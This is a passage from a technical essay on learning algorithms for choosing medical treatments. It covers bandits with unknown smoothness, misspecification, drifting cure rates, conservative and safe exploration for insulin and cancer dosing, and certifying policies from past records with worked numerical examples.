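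*Polynomial Cost of Adaptation for X-Armed Bandits* (Hadiji, 2019) shows how much regret increases when a learner does not know the limit on how the effect changes with dose, including the constant L. A learner that knows L can keep its regret to the order of L^(1/3)T^(2/3), which is 4T^(2/3) when L is 64. If a learner that does not know L achieves this order when L is 1, its regret when L is 64 must be at least of order 8T^(2/3), or twice as much. The increase is larger when the learner does not know even the general form of the limit, for example whether the effect can change in proportion to the difference in dose or to its square root. Hadiji's algorithm handles this case too, but on Lipschitz problems its regret is of order T^(3/4) at the setting he gives as representative. For a million patients, ignoring constants, that is about 31,600 instead of 10,000.

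The algorithm starts with many closely spaced doses. Each later stage lasts twice as long as the one before and uses half as many doses, but the learner can also repeat the mix of doses from any earlier stage, so it does not lose a good dose that falls between the remaining ones. Hadiji notes that the obstacle disappears if all that matters is simple regret, the shortfall of the dose recommended at the end of a trial.

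Gur, Momeni and Wager (2019), in *Smoothness-Adaptive Contextual Bandits*, proved a similar result for two treatments and patients who differ, which is closer to RELEAF's problem. In medical terms, their argument compares two scenarios. In the first, the cure rates of two drugs follow straight lines that cross at age sixty, with drug A worse for younger patients. The second is the same, except that drug A is also better for a small group just under sixty. A learner that is as efficient as possible in the first scenario seldom gives drug A to people in that group, so in the second scenario it is unlikely to detect that drug A is better for them.

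In one example, the best possible regret for Lipschitz effects is of order T^(1/3), but a learner that performs optimally for a certain smoother class of effects must have regret of at least order T^(0.4) on some Lipschitz problem. An existing algorithm experiments more than it needs to if it is set to assume too little smoothness. If it is set to assume too much, its worst-case regret grows in proportion to the number of patients, so the average patient's loss in that case never shrinks.

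Gur and colleagues show that a learner does not need to know the smoothness in advance if the effects are self-similar, meaning about as irregular on a large scale as on a small one. The learner can then infer the fine detail from the coarse pattern, and its regret can match the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. *Nonparametric Bandits with Single-Index Rewards* (2025) extends this result to rewards that depend on one weighted combination of the patient's variables. But self-similarity excludes a drug that works equally well for everyone outside a narrow band, and a hospital would need a medical reason to rule that case out.

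### The wrong number of variables

RELEAF also needs an upper limit on how many variables affect how well each drug works. Suppose the hospital sets this limit to one, but drug B's effect depends on two variables, a genetic marker and kidney function. Half of the patients have the marker and half have good kidneys, independently of each other. Drug B cures 90 per cent of those who have both or neither, and 10 per cent of the rest. Drug A cures 40 per cent of everyone.

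Suppose a patient has the marker and poor kidneys, so drug B would give her a 0.1 chance of a cure. The recorded cure rate among patients who match her on both variables is also 0.1, but for every other pair of variables it is 0.5, because the two kinds of patient average out. RELEAF looks for a variable whose pairs all have the same cure rate. The marker fails this test because its pairs range from 0.1 to 0.5, while age passes because all its pairs are at 0.5. RELEAF therefore treats age as the relevant variable, estimates drug B's cure rate at 0.5 and gives her drug B instead of drug A. Half of all patients are treated this way, and their chance of a cure is 0.3 lower than with drug A, however long the learner runs.

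I chose an extreme interaction to make the error easy to see, and weaker ones would do less damage. Raising the limit to two fixes the error, but it requires keeping records for groups of four variables.

The learner's own choices may give some warning that an assumption has failed. In a test on network security data, Tekin and van der Schaar ran RELEAF with a limit of one relevant variable and looked at which variable it selected for the action "predict attack". The most common choice accounted for 45 per cent of exploitation steps and the top two for 85 per cent, so they concluded that about two variables mattered. The same check would be less helpful in the drug example, because RELEAF would spread its choices over the irrelevant variables. That might alert the staff that something was wrong, but it would not point them to the marker or the kidneys.

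### How wrong can a linear model be?

A linear model needs far fewer patients, but cure rates rarely follow straight lines exactly. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, measure the model's error by ζ, a bound on how far the true expected reward can be from the linear approximation. Let d be the number of weights and Δ the smallest gap between the best action and any other, over all patients. Apart from constants and logarithms, they show that

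$$\zeta\le\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt d}$$

is enough for a learner to achieve the same limit on regret, of order d²/Δ, as if the model were exactly right. When ζ is larger than this, efficient learning is impossible in general. Their algorithm fits the model only to patients about whom it is still very uncertain, instead of adding every new patient to the regression.

With ten weights and a gap of 0.1, the linear model must be accurate to within about 0.03 for everyone. Suppose the drug from the earlier example cures 70 per cent of middle-aged patients and 30 per cent of the youngest and oldest, with a steady change in between. The best straight line is flat at 50 per cent and is wrong by up to 0.2. The condition would then require a gap of about 0.63 for every patient, which few pairs of treatments could meet.

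The condition must hold for every patient, which causes a further difficulty. If one drug is better for the young and another for the old, there is usually an age at which they are equally good. The smallest gap between the drugs is then close to zero, so even a tiny error in the model violates the condition. A tolerance ε would again excuse wrong choices near that age, but it would have to cover both the model's error and random variation, and more patients would reduce only the random variation.

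### A drug that stops working

So far we have assumed that cure rates stay fixed. In practice, bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, surgeons improve with experience, and a hospital may start to receive sicker patients. If the hospital records whatever has changed, the learner can treat it as part of the context. Otherwise, old outcomes become a misleading guide to current cure rates.

RELEAF is slow to detect a change in cure rates because it records nothing in exploitation steps. In the earlier example of a hospital whose patients are nearly identical, each cell contains about 8,550 trials of each drug at patient 50,000. Suppose drug A's cure rate then falls from 0.6 to 0.4 while drug B's stays at 0.5. The required number of trials grows so slowly that by patient 100,000 the learner has added only about 355 trials of drug A, and its average has dropped only to 0.592. RELEAF discards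 the old records when the intervals next split, at about patient 675,000. By then, about 624,000 people have received the worse drug in exploitation steps, and about 62,000 fewer of them have been cured than if they had received drug B.

Recording every outcome would help a great deal, because drug A's average would then fall below drug B's after roughly 18,000 more patients. However, RELEAF's proof does not cover a version that learns while exploiting. Discarding old outcomes would help more. If the staff restarted drug A's record at the moment of the change, one of the time-uniform intervals described earlier would exclude the old cure rate after about 81 patients. The staff do not know when the change happens, so a monitoring method has to keep only recent outcomes or test many possible starting points, and either approach needs more patients.

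Monitoring the drug in use does not reveal that the other one has improved. For that, the learner must keep trying both drugs at a steady rate. Suppose drug A stays at 0.6 but drug B rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and that about 81 new trials of drug B are needed to notice:

| Share of patients who get drug B as a check | Cures lost per 10,000 patients before the change | Patients treated before the learner notices | Cures lost in that time |
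|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 50 | 1,620 | about 300 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 8,100 | about 1,600 |

No monitoring can preserve the original guarantee if cure rates can change without warning, because the first patient after a change may get the wrong drug in an exploitation step, and no record of earlier patients could have prevented it. A hospital can get a weaker guarantee by assuming a limit on how fast cure rates change. If they move by at most 0.01 per 1,000 patients, an average over the latest 1,000 is out of date by at most 0.01, and the hospital can add that to the tolerance. This limit is a Lipschitz constant for time, and it is just as hard to know in advance, since a new resistant strain could make cure rates change faster than the limit allows within a week.

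### Late and unreliable outcomes

RELEAF updates its records before the next patient arrives, but many medical outcomes take months. If a hospital treats 20 patients a week and judges success by survival at six months, it will have treated 520 people before it knows the first result. Under the fixed plan, the staff would have to wait six months after the last trial before choosing a drug. If they kept splitting patients evenly during that time, 260 more would receive the worse drug. At a gap of 0.1, that means 26 lost successes. The guarantee still holds, provided the learner counts a trial only when its outcome is complete.

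Using partial results can bias the comparison because bad outcomes often arrive before good ones. Suppose 20 per cent of patients die within a month of an operation and none die later, while 5 per cent of the original group given a drug die every month. After six months, 80 per cent of the surgical patients and 70 per cent of the drug patients are alive. After one month, the figures are 80 and 95 per cent, so a learner that relied on them would confidently choose the drug. Giving every patient the same six months of follow-up removes this bias.

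Wrongly recorded outcomes do less harm if the mistakes are random than if they favour one drug. Suppose the true cure rates are 0.6 for drug A and 0.5 for drug B. If staff misrecord one outcome in ten, whichever drug the patient took, the rates appear as 0.58 and 0.5. Drug A still looks better, but the gap has shrunk by a fifth, so the learner needs about 56 per cent more trials to detect it. If doctors instead hope that drug B works and record 30 per cent of its failures as cures, its apparent rate becomes 0.65, and the learner settles on the worse drug with high confidence. The usual protection is to have the outcome judged by someone who does not know which drug the patient took.

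A hospital may also replace the outcome it cares about, such as survival, with a surrogate it can measure sooner, such as tumour size. The guarantee then applies only to the surrogate. If the surrogate value of each drug is off by up to 0.05, a tolerance of 0.1 permits a real loss of up to 0.2, because one drug's value may be too high and the other's too low. Faster results do not reduce this error, and only long-term follow-up of at least some patients can show how large it is.

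### A simulated cancer treatment

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied both unreliable measurements and changing disease in a simulation of advanced prostate cancer. The tumour contains cells that the drug abiraterone suppresses and others that resist it. Continuous treatment depletes the sensitive cells, and the resistant ones then grow without competition. Pausing the drug keeps enough sensitive cells alive to hold back the resistant ones.

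In a pilot trial with 17 patients, doctors paused treatment when PSA, a blood marker that roughly tracks tumour size, fell below half of its starting value. They resumed it when PSA returned to that value. The median time before the cancer progressed was more than twice that of a separate group on continuous treatment. This rule, AT50, uses the same thresholds for everyone, so Xie and colleagues trained a policy on simulated patients to make monthly treatment decisions from each patient's whole PSA history. Unlike choices in a bandit problem, each of these decisions affects the patient's condition at the next one.

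They trained a second version with random errors of up to about 20 per cent in the PSA readings. They trained a third against an adversary, a program that controlled the disease in a quarter of the months. It chose from 32 variants of the disease, which differ in how fast the cells grow and how strongly they compete. The table gives the average number of months before progression, out of a possible 65, for simulated versions of 32 real patients whom the researchers had not used to construct the training population:

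| Policy | Model correct, PSA exact | PSA errors | Disease varies at random | Adversary controls every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous treatment | 14.7 | 14.7 | 15.0 | 10.9 |
| AT50 | 25.3 | 16.2 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Ordinary learned policy | 48.6 | 26.9 | 46.1 | 13.6 |
| Trained with PSA errors | 43.5 | 42.1 | 46.6 | 22.0 |
| Trained against an adversary | 46.0 | 31.9 | 52.8 | 20.8 |

PSA errors remove almost two thirds of the ordinary learned policy's gain over continuous treatment, and most of AT50's, partly because they can delay treatment. A tumour 20 per cent above its starting size counts as progression, but a reading 18 per cent too low would make it appear to be 98 per cent of its starting size, so AT50 would not yet resume treatment.

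The averages also hide differences between patients. In a larger test with 1,000 simulated patients, 0.2 per cent progressed more than three months earlier under the ordinary learned policy than under continuous treatment. PSA errors raised this share to 14.4 per cent. It was 2.0 per cent for the policy trained with such errors.

Xie and colleagues recommend training against an adversary as the default because it loses little performance when the model is right. I think the table supports this less clearly than they suggest. The policy trained with PSA errors does far better when the readings are unreliable, and on these 32 patients it also does slightly better when the adversary controls every month. In the larger test, however, each policy performed best against the kind of problem it was trained for.

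The simulated errors may also be easier to correct than real ones. They are independent from month to month, so a policy that uses the whole history can average them out. In the model, sensitive and resistant cells produce equal amounts of PSA. If resistant cells produced less, the readings would be too low every month as the tumour became dangerous, and a longer history would not correct them. Xie and colleagues cite evidence that scans can show progression without any rise in PSA.

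One theorem does give a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, but it covers only the policy's average performance over a population, and the number of simulated patients needed grows with the number of possible histories. Even if each monthly reading were only "high" or "low", 65 months of readings and decisions would allow more than 10³⁸ histories. A second theorem removes this dependence on the number of histories by assuming that patients with similar tumours do similarly well under any given policy. To calculate this second guarantee, a hospital would again have to supply a value for a Lipschitz constant.

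## How can patients be protected while the learner still explores?

The exploitation guarantee does not cover exploration steps. In those steps, RELEAF does not use data on how well each drug has worked, so a patient may receive a drug that has failed in nearly everyone like her, only because it is a few trials short of the required number.

Other methods limit the total harm that exploration can do, confine it to doses that are probably safe, or avoid deliberate exploration altogether.

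### A floor under the total

A hospital that adopts a learner usually has a way of treating the disease already, such as a standard drug. This is its baseline policy. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, require that the learner's total expected reward never fall far below what the baseline would have earned. If μ₀ is the baseline's expected reward and α is the share of it that the hospital is willing to lose, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

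$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{a_s}\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t\quad\text{for every } t .$$

Suppose the standard drug cures 50 per cent of patients, the hospital knows this from long use, and α is 0.1. The floor is then 0.45 cures per patient. Each patient on the standard drug adds 0.05 to a budget. A new drug might cure nobody, so giving it to one patient could use up 0.45 of that budget. The learner must therefore give nine patients the standard drug before it can try the new one.

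Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, repeats this test for every patient. It first picks a drug the way ordinary UCB does. It then calculates the budget, counting the current patient, on the assumption that every new drug is only as good as the lower end of its interval. If the budget stays at zero or above, the patient gets that drug. Otherwise she gets the standard one.

The test becomes easier to pass as the lower end rises. With δ = 0.05 and the time-uniform intervals of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, the next patient can take the new drug only if at least this many people have taken the standard one:

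| Patients already on the new drug | If it has cured 60% of them | If it has cured 40% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 79 | 99 |
| 30 | 93 | 217 |
| 100 | 43 | 447 |
| 300 | 0 | 922 |

If the new drug cures 60 per cent, the floor never requires more than 93 patients to receive the standard drug. Each of those 93 would have had a 0.1 better chance of a cure with the new drug, so the floor loses about nine cures, however many patients follow. The entire loss arises because the learner does not know the new drug's cure rate. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* compares its methods with an "oracle" that can evaluate the floor exactly. Here the oracle would need no patients on the standard drug, because 0.6 is above the floor.

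If the new drug cures only 40 per cent of patients, UCB stops using it after about 321 trials. Without the floor, the first 321 patients would all get the new drug, and about 32 of them would miss a cure. With the floor, the learner spreads the same 321 trials over nearly 1,300 patients. It loses just as many cures, but more slowly, so the staff have time to notice and stop the experiment.

Wu and colleagues prove that, with K new drugs and n patients, the regret is at most of order

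$$\sqrt{nKL}+\frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

where L is a logarithmic term. The first part is the usual limit for UCB and the second is the price of the floor. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid an extra cost of order K/(αμ₀) in the worst case. A strict floor is therefore expensive. With α = 0.01 instead of 0.1, the successful new drug in the table would have to wait for about 1,377 patients on the standard drug, at a cost of 138 cures.

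A cruder method is to build up the whole budget first. If a learner could lose up to 200 cures over its lifetime, the hospital would treat 4,000 patients with the standard drug and then let the learner choose treatments freely. Wu and colleagues show that this method multiplies the worst-case regret instead of adding to it. In their simulations, the baseline had a reward of 0.5, one action was better at 0.6 and three were worse at 0.4. Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as ordinary UCB, and a variant that has to learn the baseline's reward did only slightly worse.

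### What a floor leaves out

A floor on the total does little to protect any particular patient. After 1,000 patients on the standard drug, the budget is 50 cures, enough to give a useless drug to 111 people in a row. UCB would drop such a drug after 11 straight failures, but the floor does not require this.

The problem is worse when patients differ. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the floor to linear models, in which the baseline may also choose a different treatment for each patient. Its algorithm tests an exploratory choice against the worst weights that the data have not ruled out. The floor still applies to the total over all patients, so if α is 0.1 and the standard drug works equally well for everyone, the hospital could give a useless drug to every member of a group that makes up a tenth of its patients and still meet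 the floor. A separate floor for each group would prevent this, but each group would then have to build its own budget.

Kazerouni and colleagues prove that the number of patients who receive the baseline because of the floor stays below a constant. With ten weights, α = 0.1, δ = 0.05, a baseline that cures half of all patients and modest values for the other quantities, the constant is more than 60 million. *Stochastic Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2022) adds a second constant for when the learner knows only the distribution of contexts, not the context itself.

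The floor also concerns expected cures, and actual cures may fall below it by chance. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) puts the floor under the rewards the learner actually receives, but assumes that the baseline always yields the same known reward. A drug that cures half of its patients doesn't meet this assumption. Half the time, the first patient is not cured, and the number of cures is below the floor before any experiment has begun. According to *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), allowing for this kind of luck would require a margin that grows like √t. That paper deals with problems in which each action affects what happens next, and it adds that returning to the baseline may not rebuild the budget immediately. A patient weakened by an experimental drug may do badly on the standard drug too.

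### Doses near a safe one

If an overdose can kill, the limit has to hold for each patient separately, because extra cures among earlier patients do not make up for a death. In 2015, Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause published SafeOpt, a method for this that tries an action only if confidence bounds place its expected outcome within a safety limit.

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies SafeOpt to flying robots. The learner starts from settings known to be safe. Within the current safe set, it considers the settings that might be the best and those that might enlarge the set, and tries the one with the most uncertain outcome. If there are several limits, such as limits on different side effects, a setting must satisfy all of them, as in *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023).

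The learner can judge untried actions because similar actions have similar effects. SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of uncertainty for every dose, including untried ones. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) points out that Sui and colleagues also assume a Lipschitz limit on how fast the effect can change.

Too little insulin leaves blood glucose too high, and too much can push it dangerously low. *ESCADA* (Demirel, Celik and Tekin, 2021) sets the safe range after a meal at 70 to 180 mg/dl, with a target of 112.5. Suppose four units of insulin bring a patient's glucose to 150 after a certain meal, give or take 2, and changing the dose changes her level by at most 50 per unit. At four units her level is at most 152, which is 28 below the upper limit, so any dose within 0.56 units (28/50) of that dose is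 also safe.

The learner can now try 4.56 units. If this brings her to 128, again give or take 2, she is at least 50 below the upper limit and 56 above the lower one. The learner can therefore change the next dose by up to a full unit in either direction. If each unit lowers her glucose by 40, the ideal dose is just under five units, and the learner has reached it safely in two steps.

### Why must the hospital know a safe dose at the start?

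Each step in this example relies on a dose that the learner has already shown to be safe. Before the first trial there is no such dose, because without data the learner cannot rule out a dangerous glucose level at any dose. The first safe dose has to come from another source, such as a clinician or the formulas that patients already use. ESCADA needs such a starting dose for every kind of patient and meal.

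With such a starting set, Demirel and colleagues prove that

$$\Pr\big(T_{\min}\le f(z_t,d_t)\le T_{\max}\ \text{ for every } t\big)\;\ge\;1-\delta,$$

where f(z, d) is the expected glucose level of a patient with context z who takes dose d. This covers exploration as well as exploitation, but it concerns the expected level. If the expected level is 75 and individual results vary around it with a standard deviation of 10, the patient still has about a 31 per cent chance of falling below 70.

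A learner that starts at a safe dose can never reach a better one if dangerous doses lie between them. If the choice is between two unrelated drugs, results from one give no information about the other, so the learner can never show that the second drug is safe. The method therefore suits choosing a dose much better than choosing a drug.

Safety also slows learning. Demirel and colleagues criticise SafeOpt for using trials at the edge of the safe set just to enlarge it. Their algorithm, ESCADA, explores this way only when no safe dose could plausibly hit the target. They prove that ESCADA's safety rule adds at most a constant to the regret, but the proof covers only a single kind of patient and meal, and it assumes that the learner can reach the best dose through a series of safe doses.

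The intervals in the proof are very wide. If δ = 0.05 and the term that measures how much the data can reveal equals 1, they extend more than 200 standard deviations on either side of the estimate by the fifteenth observation. An estimate with a standard deviation of 1 mg/dl would then have an interval wider than the entire safe range.

### Simulated insulin doses

Demirel and colleagues tested ESCADA on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes (ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children) in a simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Each method recommended 15 successive doses for each of 30 different meals per patient, a total of 13,500 doses per method. The starting doses came from a standard calculator, and some were unsafe. In a second test, the researchers tuned the calculator to each patient so that its doses were almost always safe.

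| Method | Glucose too low | Glucose too high |
|---|---|---|
| Standard calculator alone | 6.1% | 14.3% |
| Learner without a safe set | 1.8% | 4.9% |
| ESCADA, standard calculator | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| ESCADA, tuned calculator | 0.07% | 0.2% |

ESCADA recovered from many bad starting doses, although its proof does not cover them. Even with the tuned calculator, roughly three dozen of the 13,500 doses had an unsafe result, while the guarantee would require no unsafe results in at least a share 1 − δ of runs. The proof assumes that starting doses are always safe, so doses that are almost always safe do not satisfy it.

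These figures come from a test in which the learner was given one meal at a time. When it moved between meals and could apply what it learned from one to the others, the safe set mattered much less. Glucose was too high after 0.6 per cent of doses with or without the safe set, and too low after 0.05 per cent with it and 0.1 per cent without it. The unrestricted learner also had lower regret.

In another test, a clinical dietician saw 20 past meals for each of five virtual adults and recommended doses for 20 more. She did slightly worse than the calculator. ESCADA, given the same data, did clearly better than both. She worked only from a list of numbers, so this is weak evidence about how a clinician would do with a real patient.

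### Ruling doses out instead of in

Early cancer trials often have to find a dose that works without being too toxic. *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm for this called SEEDA. It is designed to treat as many participants effectively as possible while keeping the average toxicity across the trial below a limit θ with probability at least 1 − δ.

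SEEDA assumes that toxicity rises with dose along a curve of known shape with one unknown number, a:

$$p_k=\left(\frac{\tanh d_k+1}{2}\right)^{a},$$

where p_k is the chance of a toxic reaction at the k-th dose, and d_k represents that dose on a suitable scale. Results at any dose therefore tell the learner something about all of them. The fraction in brackets is below 1, so a larger a means lower toxicity.

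Before each choice, SEEDA adds a margin of uncertainty to its estimate of a and admits every dose whose toxicity would then be below θ. The margin makes each dose look *less* toxic. Suppose θ is 0.35, a dose has a true toxicity of 0.45, the estimate of a is correct at 1 and the margin is 0.5. The learner computes 0.45^1.5, or about 0.30, and admits the dose. Shen and colleagues say that the admitted doses satisfy the limit with high confidence, but their rule excludes a dose only once the data show that it is too toxic. SafeOpt instead requires the data to show that a dose is safe before admitting it. SEEDA also begins by giving every dose once, including the most toxic.

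Their main simulation shows the difference. It had six doses, 300 groups of three patients, and a toxicity limit of 0.35. The third and fourth doses were within the limit and as effective as any, while the top two had toxicities of 0.45 and 0.60. SEEDA gave the top two doses to 17 per cent of patients, or about 155 of 900. Average toxicity was still only about 0.20 because the other patients received much milder doses.

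SEEDA met the trial's safety standard. It also exposed fewer patients to the top two doses than any established method in the comparison. Ordinary UCB, which ignores toxicity, gave those doses to 45 per cent of patients, and the continual reassessment method, a standard design for such trials, gave them to 63 per cent. SEEDA recommended the third or fourth dose in about 95 per cent of trials.

Its proof shows that the expected number of patients given excessive doses stays below a constant, however large the trial. In a simulation based on data from a real dose study, but with invented toxicities, the two most toxic doses each went to 0.33 per cent of patients, or one group in 300. The compulsory first test of each dose would account for about that many on its own. A trial that started at the lowest dose and worked upwards could use the same toxicity curve without those compulsory tests.

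### When differences between patients do the exploring

A greedy learner always gives the current patient the treatment it estimates to be best, so no one receives a seemingly worse treatment for the sake of later patients. But as with the current-belief rule, the learner may abandon a good drug after some early bad luck.

*Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) shows that variety among patients can remove this danger. Suppose a blood marker ranges evenly from −1 to 1, and the effect of each of two drugs, measured from a common average, is proportional to the marker. One drug is then better for patients above zero and the other for those below. A learner that matches the drugs to the wrong groups still gives each drug to half of the patients, so it keeps collecting data on both and soon finds its mistake.

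For two drugs and a linear model, the general condition is

$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[XX^{\top}\,\mathbf{1}\{X^{\top}u\ge 0\}\big]\Big)\ge\lambda_0>0\quad\text{for every } u .$$

X is the list of a patient's variables, and u is any set of weights by which the learner might divide patients between the two drugs. The smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, is zero if the patients on one side of the division do not vary in some direction. The condition therefore ensures that each drug goes to a varied group of patients, whatever the learner's current estimates are. In the blood-marker example, λ₀ is 1/6. Under this condition and some standard ones, Bastani and colleagues prove that the greedy learner's expected regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of patients, the same rate that Goldenshluger and Zeevi achieved with forced sampling.

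Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that their condition rules out any model with a constant term, which represents an advantage that one drug has equally for every patient. Most medical models have such a term, because one drug can simply be better than another. In such a model, the learner may wrongly estimate that the worse drug is better for everyone, and it will then never collect the data that would correct the error. The result also covers only two drugs, since a third might never look best for anyone.

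Without the condition, the greedy learner still succeeds with some probability. The paper's lower bound on that probability is higher when there are fewer drugs, less random variation, larger gaps and more initial trials of each drug. The paper also cites a comparison on 524 public datasets from many fields, in which greedy learning outperformed many other algorithms on more than 400.

### A switch for when greedy learning fails

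A hospital rarely knows in advance whether its patients are varied enough. The Greedy-First algorithm therefore starts greedily and, after the first t₀ patients, begins to check how varied the recipients of each drug have been. In the blood-marker example, it sums the squared marker values of each drug's recipients. If either sum is below t/24 after t patients, the algorithm switches permanently to a method with forced sampling.

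This check depends on which patients received each drug, not on how well they did. It can therefore detect a drug that the learner has stopped using, even if the drug's few results were poor. Greedy-First achieves logarithmic expected regret whether or not the patients are varied.

If they are varied, the chance of an unnecessary switch between two drugs is at most

$$\frac{2d}{C_1}\,e^{-C_1t_0},\qquad C_1=\frac{\lambda_0}{40\,x_{\max}^2},$$

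where d is the number of variables and x_max is the largest possible size of a patient's list of variables. Keeping this chance below 5 per cent in the blood-marker example requires a t₀ of about 2,200. Until then nothing would alert the staff that the learner had dropped a good drug.

When the check fails, the learner does not have to switch automatically. Bastani and colleagues suggest letting the decision-maker choose whether to test the neglected treatment on randomly selected people or discard it based on the current evidence. In a hospital, an ethics committee could review the results and make that decision before anyone received the drug as an experiment.

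None of this gives the hospital a high-confidence guarantee. The limit on regret applies only to the average over runs. A greedy learner exploits at every step, so the promise that it never picks a clearly worse treatment would have to hold from the first patient, when the learner has no data.

### Who bears the risk?

Suppose again that the standard drug is known to cure 50 per cent of patients, and that the hospital will treat 10,000 people. A new drug turns out either to cure 90 per cent or to cure nobody. The greedy learner tries it once and then keeps using it unless its record falls below 50 per cent. The floor is set at α = 0.1, and its figures assume that the observed cure rate matches the true one. The table shows the cures lost compared with always using the better drug:

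| Method | New drug cures 90% | New drug cures nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Floor under the total | about 15 | 5.5 |
| Safe set | 4,000 | 0 |
| Greedy after one trial | about 440 on average | 0.5 |

With the floor, the risk falls on the few patients who try the new drug. If the drug is useless, 11 patients receive it, scattered among the first 110. The staff can identify these patients before treatment, because the learner is departing from the standard drug, and can ask for their consent.

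With a safe set, nobody receives the new drug, because results from the standard drug cannot show that the new one is safe. The 4,000 people it would have cured go uncured, and neither they nor the staff will ever know that it would have worked. Even where the method works well, as with insulin, someone must already have taken the starting dose, often a volunteer in an earlier trial who had no such protection.

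The greedy learner's average result combines two very different outcomes. In eight runs out of nine, it keeps the new drug, which is the better one, and loses almost nothing. In the ninth, the new drug's early failures outnumber its successes, so the learner drops it and gives nearly all of the 10,000 patients the worse treatment.

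## Can a policy be certified from past records before it treats anyone?

Requiring a minimum total reward limits how much a learner may lose while it experiments on patients. A hospital with years of treatment records can also search them for a policy that would have done better than its baseline, and keep using the baseline until it finds one.

The guarantee for this offline approach covers the search as a whole. Let ρ(π) be the average expected reward per patient under a policy π, and let ρ₋ be a minimum that the hospital sets, usually the baseline's own value. The algorithm either returns a new policy or reports "No Solution Found", in which case the hospital keeps the baseline. It must satisfy

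$$\Pr\big(\text{the algorithm returns a policy }\pi\text{ with }\rho(\pi)<\rho_-\big)\;\le\;\delta .$$

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes an algorithm that certifies a new policy from past records. It estimates how well the policy would do, calculates how low its true performance could plausibly be, and returns the policy only if that lower bound is at least ρ₋.

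### Reweighting old records

Off-policy evaluation means estimating the value of one policy from records that another policy produced. In the earlier hospital example, drug A cures 70 per cent of younger patients and 50 per cent of older ones, while drug B cures 40 and 60 per cent. Suppose staff have so far given drug A to a random 80 per cent of patients and drug B to the rest. The new policy would give drug A to everyone under sixty and drug B to everyone else.

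Importance weighting multiplies each recorded outcome by the probability that the new policy would make the same choice, divided by the probability that the old policy made it. With 1,000 typical records, the calculation looks like this:

| Patients | Drug | Records | Cures | Weight | Weighted cures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | A | 400 | 280 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 350 |
| Younger | B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
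| Older | A | 400 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Older | B | 100 | 60 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 300 |

The old policy cured 580 of the 1,000 patients, and the new one would cure an estimated 650. Each older patient on drug B counts five times because the old policy gave that drug to only one older patient in five. If treatment involves several decisions, a patient's weight is the product of the ratios for each decision.

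The estimate is right on average, as long as cure rates have not changed since the records were made and the hospital knows the probability with which it chose each past treatment.

### How low could the true value be?

Five extra cures among the older patients on drug B would add 25 to the weighted total, so luck in that group has a large effect. In *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) therefore proposed a lower confidence bound on a new policy's value. Their policy improvement paper compares three ways to calculate such a bound. A concentration inequality, similar to Hoeffding's, makes no assumption about how the weighted outcomes vary. Student's t-test treats their average as normally distributed. The bootstrap recalculates the average on 2,000 random resamples of the records.

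For our 1,000 records and δ = 0.05, the t-test gives a lower bound of 0.586, just above the baseline's 0.58, so the new policy passes. The concentration inequality gives a lower bound of only 0.50, and we would need about 3,400 records to raise it to 0.58. Thomas and his co-authors call their algorithm "safe" only when it uses the concentration inequality. They call it "semi-safe" when it uses either of the other two methods, because those rely on assumptions that are usually false but reasonable.

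Full rigour also required more data in their experiments. In a standard test problem, driving an underpowered car up a hill, the concentration inequality led to improvements after 900 recorded attempts, or 400 with a more careful search. The bootstrap needed as few as 50. The algorithm wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6 per cent of cases, whichever method it used, although δ allowed 5 per cent.

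Thomas and colleagues set the minimum ρ₋ to an estimate of the old policy's value, but a cure rate of 0.58 estimated from 1,000 patients could be off by 0.03. If the true rate is 0.61, the algorithm may approve a policy that is worse than the old one without breaking its guarantee. A hospital can avoid this by requiring the lower bound on the new policy's cure rate to exceed an upper bound on the old policy's.

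### Separate records for choosing and testing

Suppose a computer tests each of 100 policies on the same records with δ = 0.05, and all of them are slightly worse than the baseline. About five could pass by luck, and the computer would then recommend one of them. To prevent this, Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the records to choose a single candidate and the other four fifths to test it once.

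The search looks for the policy with the highest estimated value among those predicted to pass the test. When records are scarce, it tends to pick policies that fit chance patterns in the sample. The more careful version therefore limits how far a candidate may move from the old policy. If it may move halfway, a treatment that doctors chose with probability 0.4 under the old policy must have a probability between 0.2 and 0.7 under the new one.

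The guarantee weakens with each round if a hospital repeats the process every month. The published paper put the chance of at least one bad policy in k rounds at no more than 2δ, but *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects this limit to kδ. After 20 rounds with δ = 0.05, the limit is 1, so it guarantees nothing. Keeping the total at 0.05 over those 20 rounds requires δ = 0.0025 in each round, and in our example the t-test would then need about 2,400 test records per round instead of about 840.

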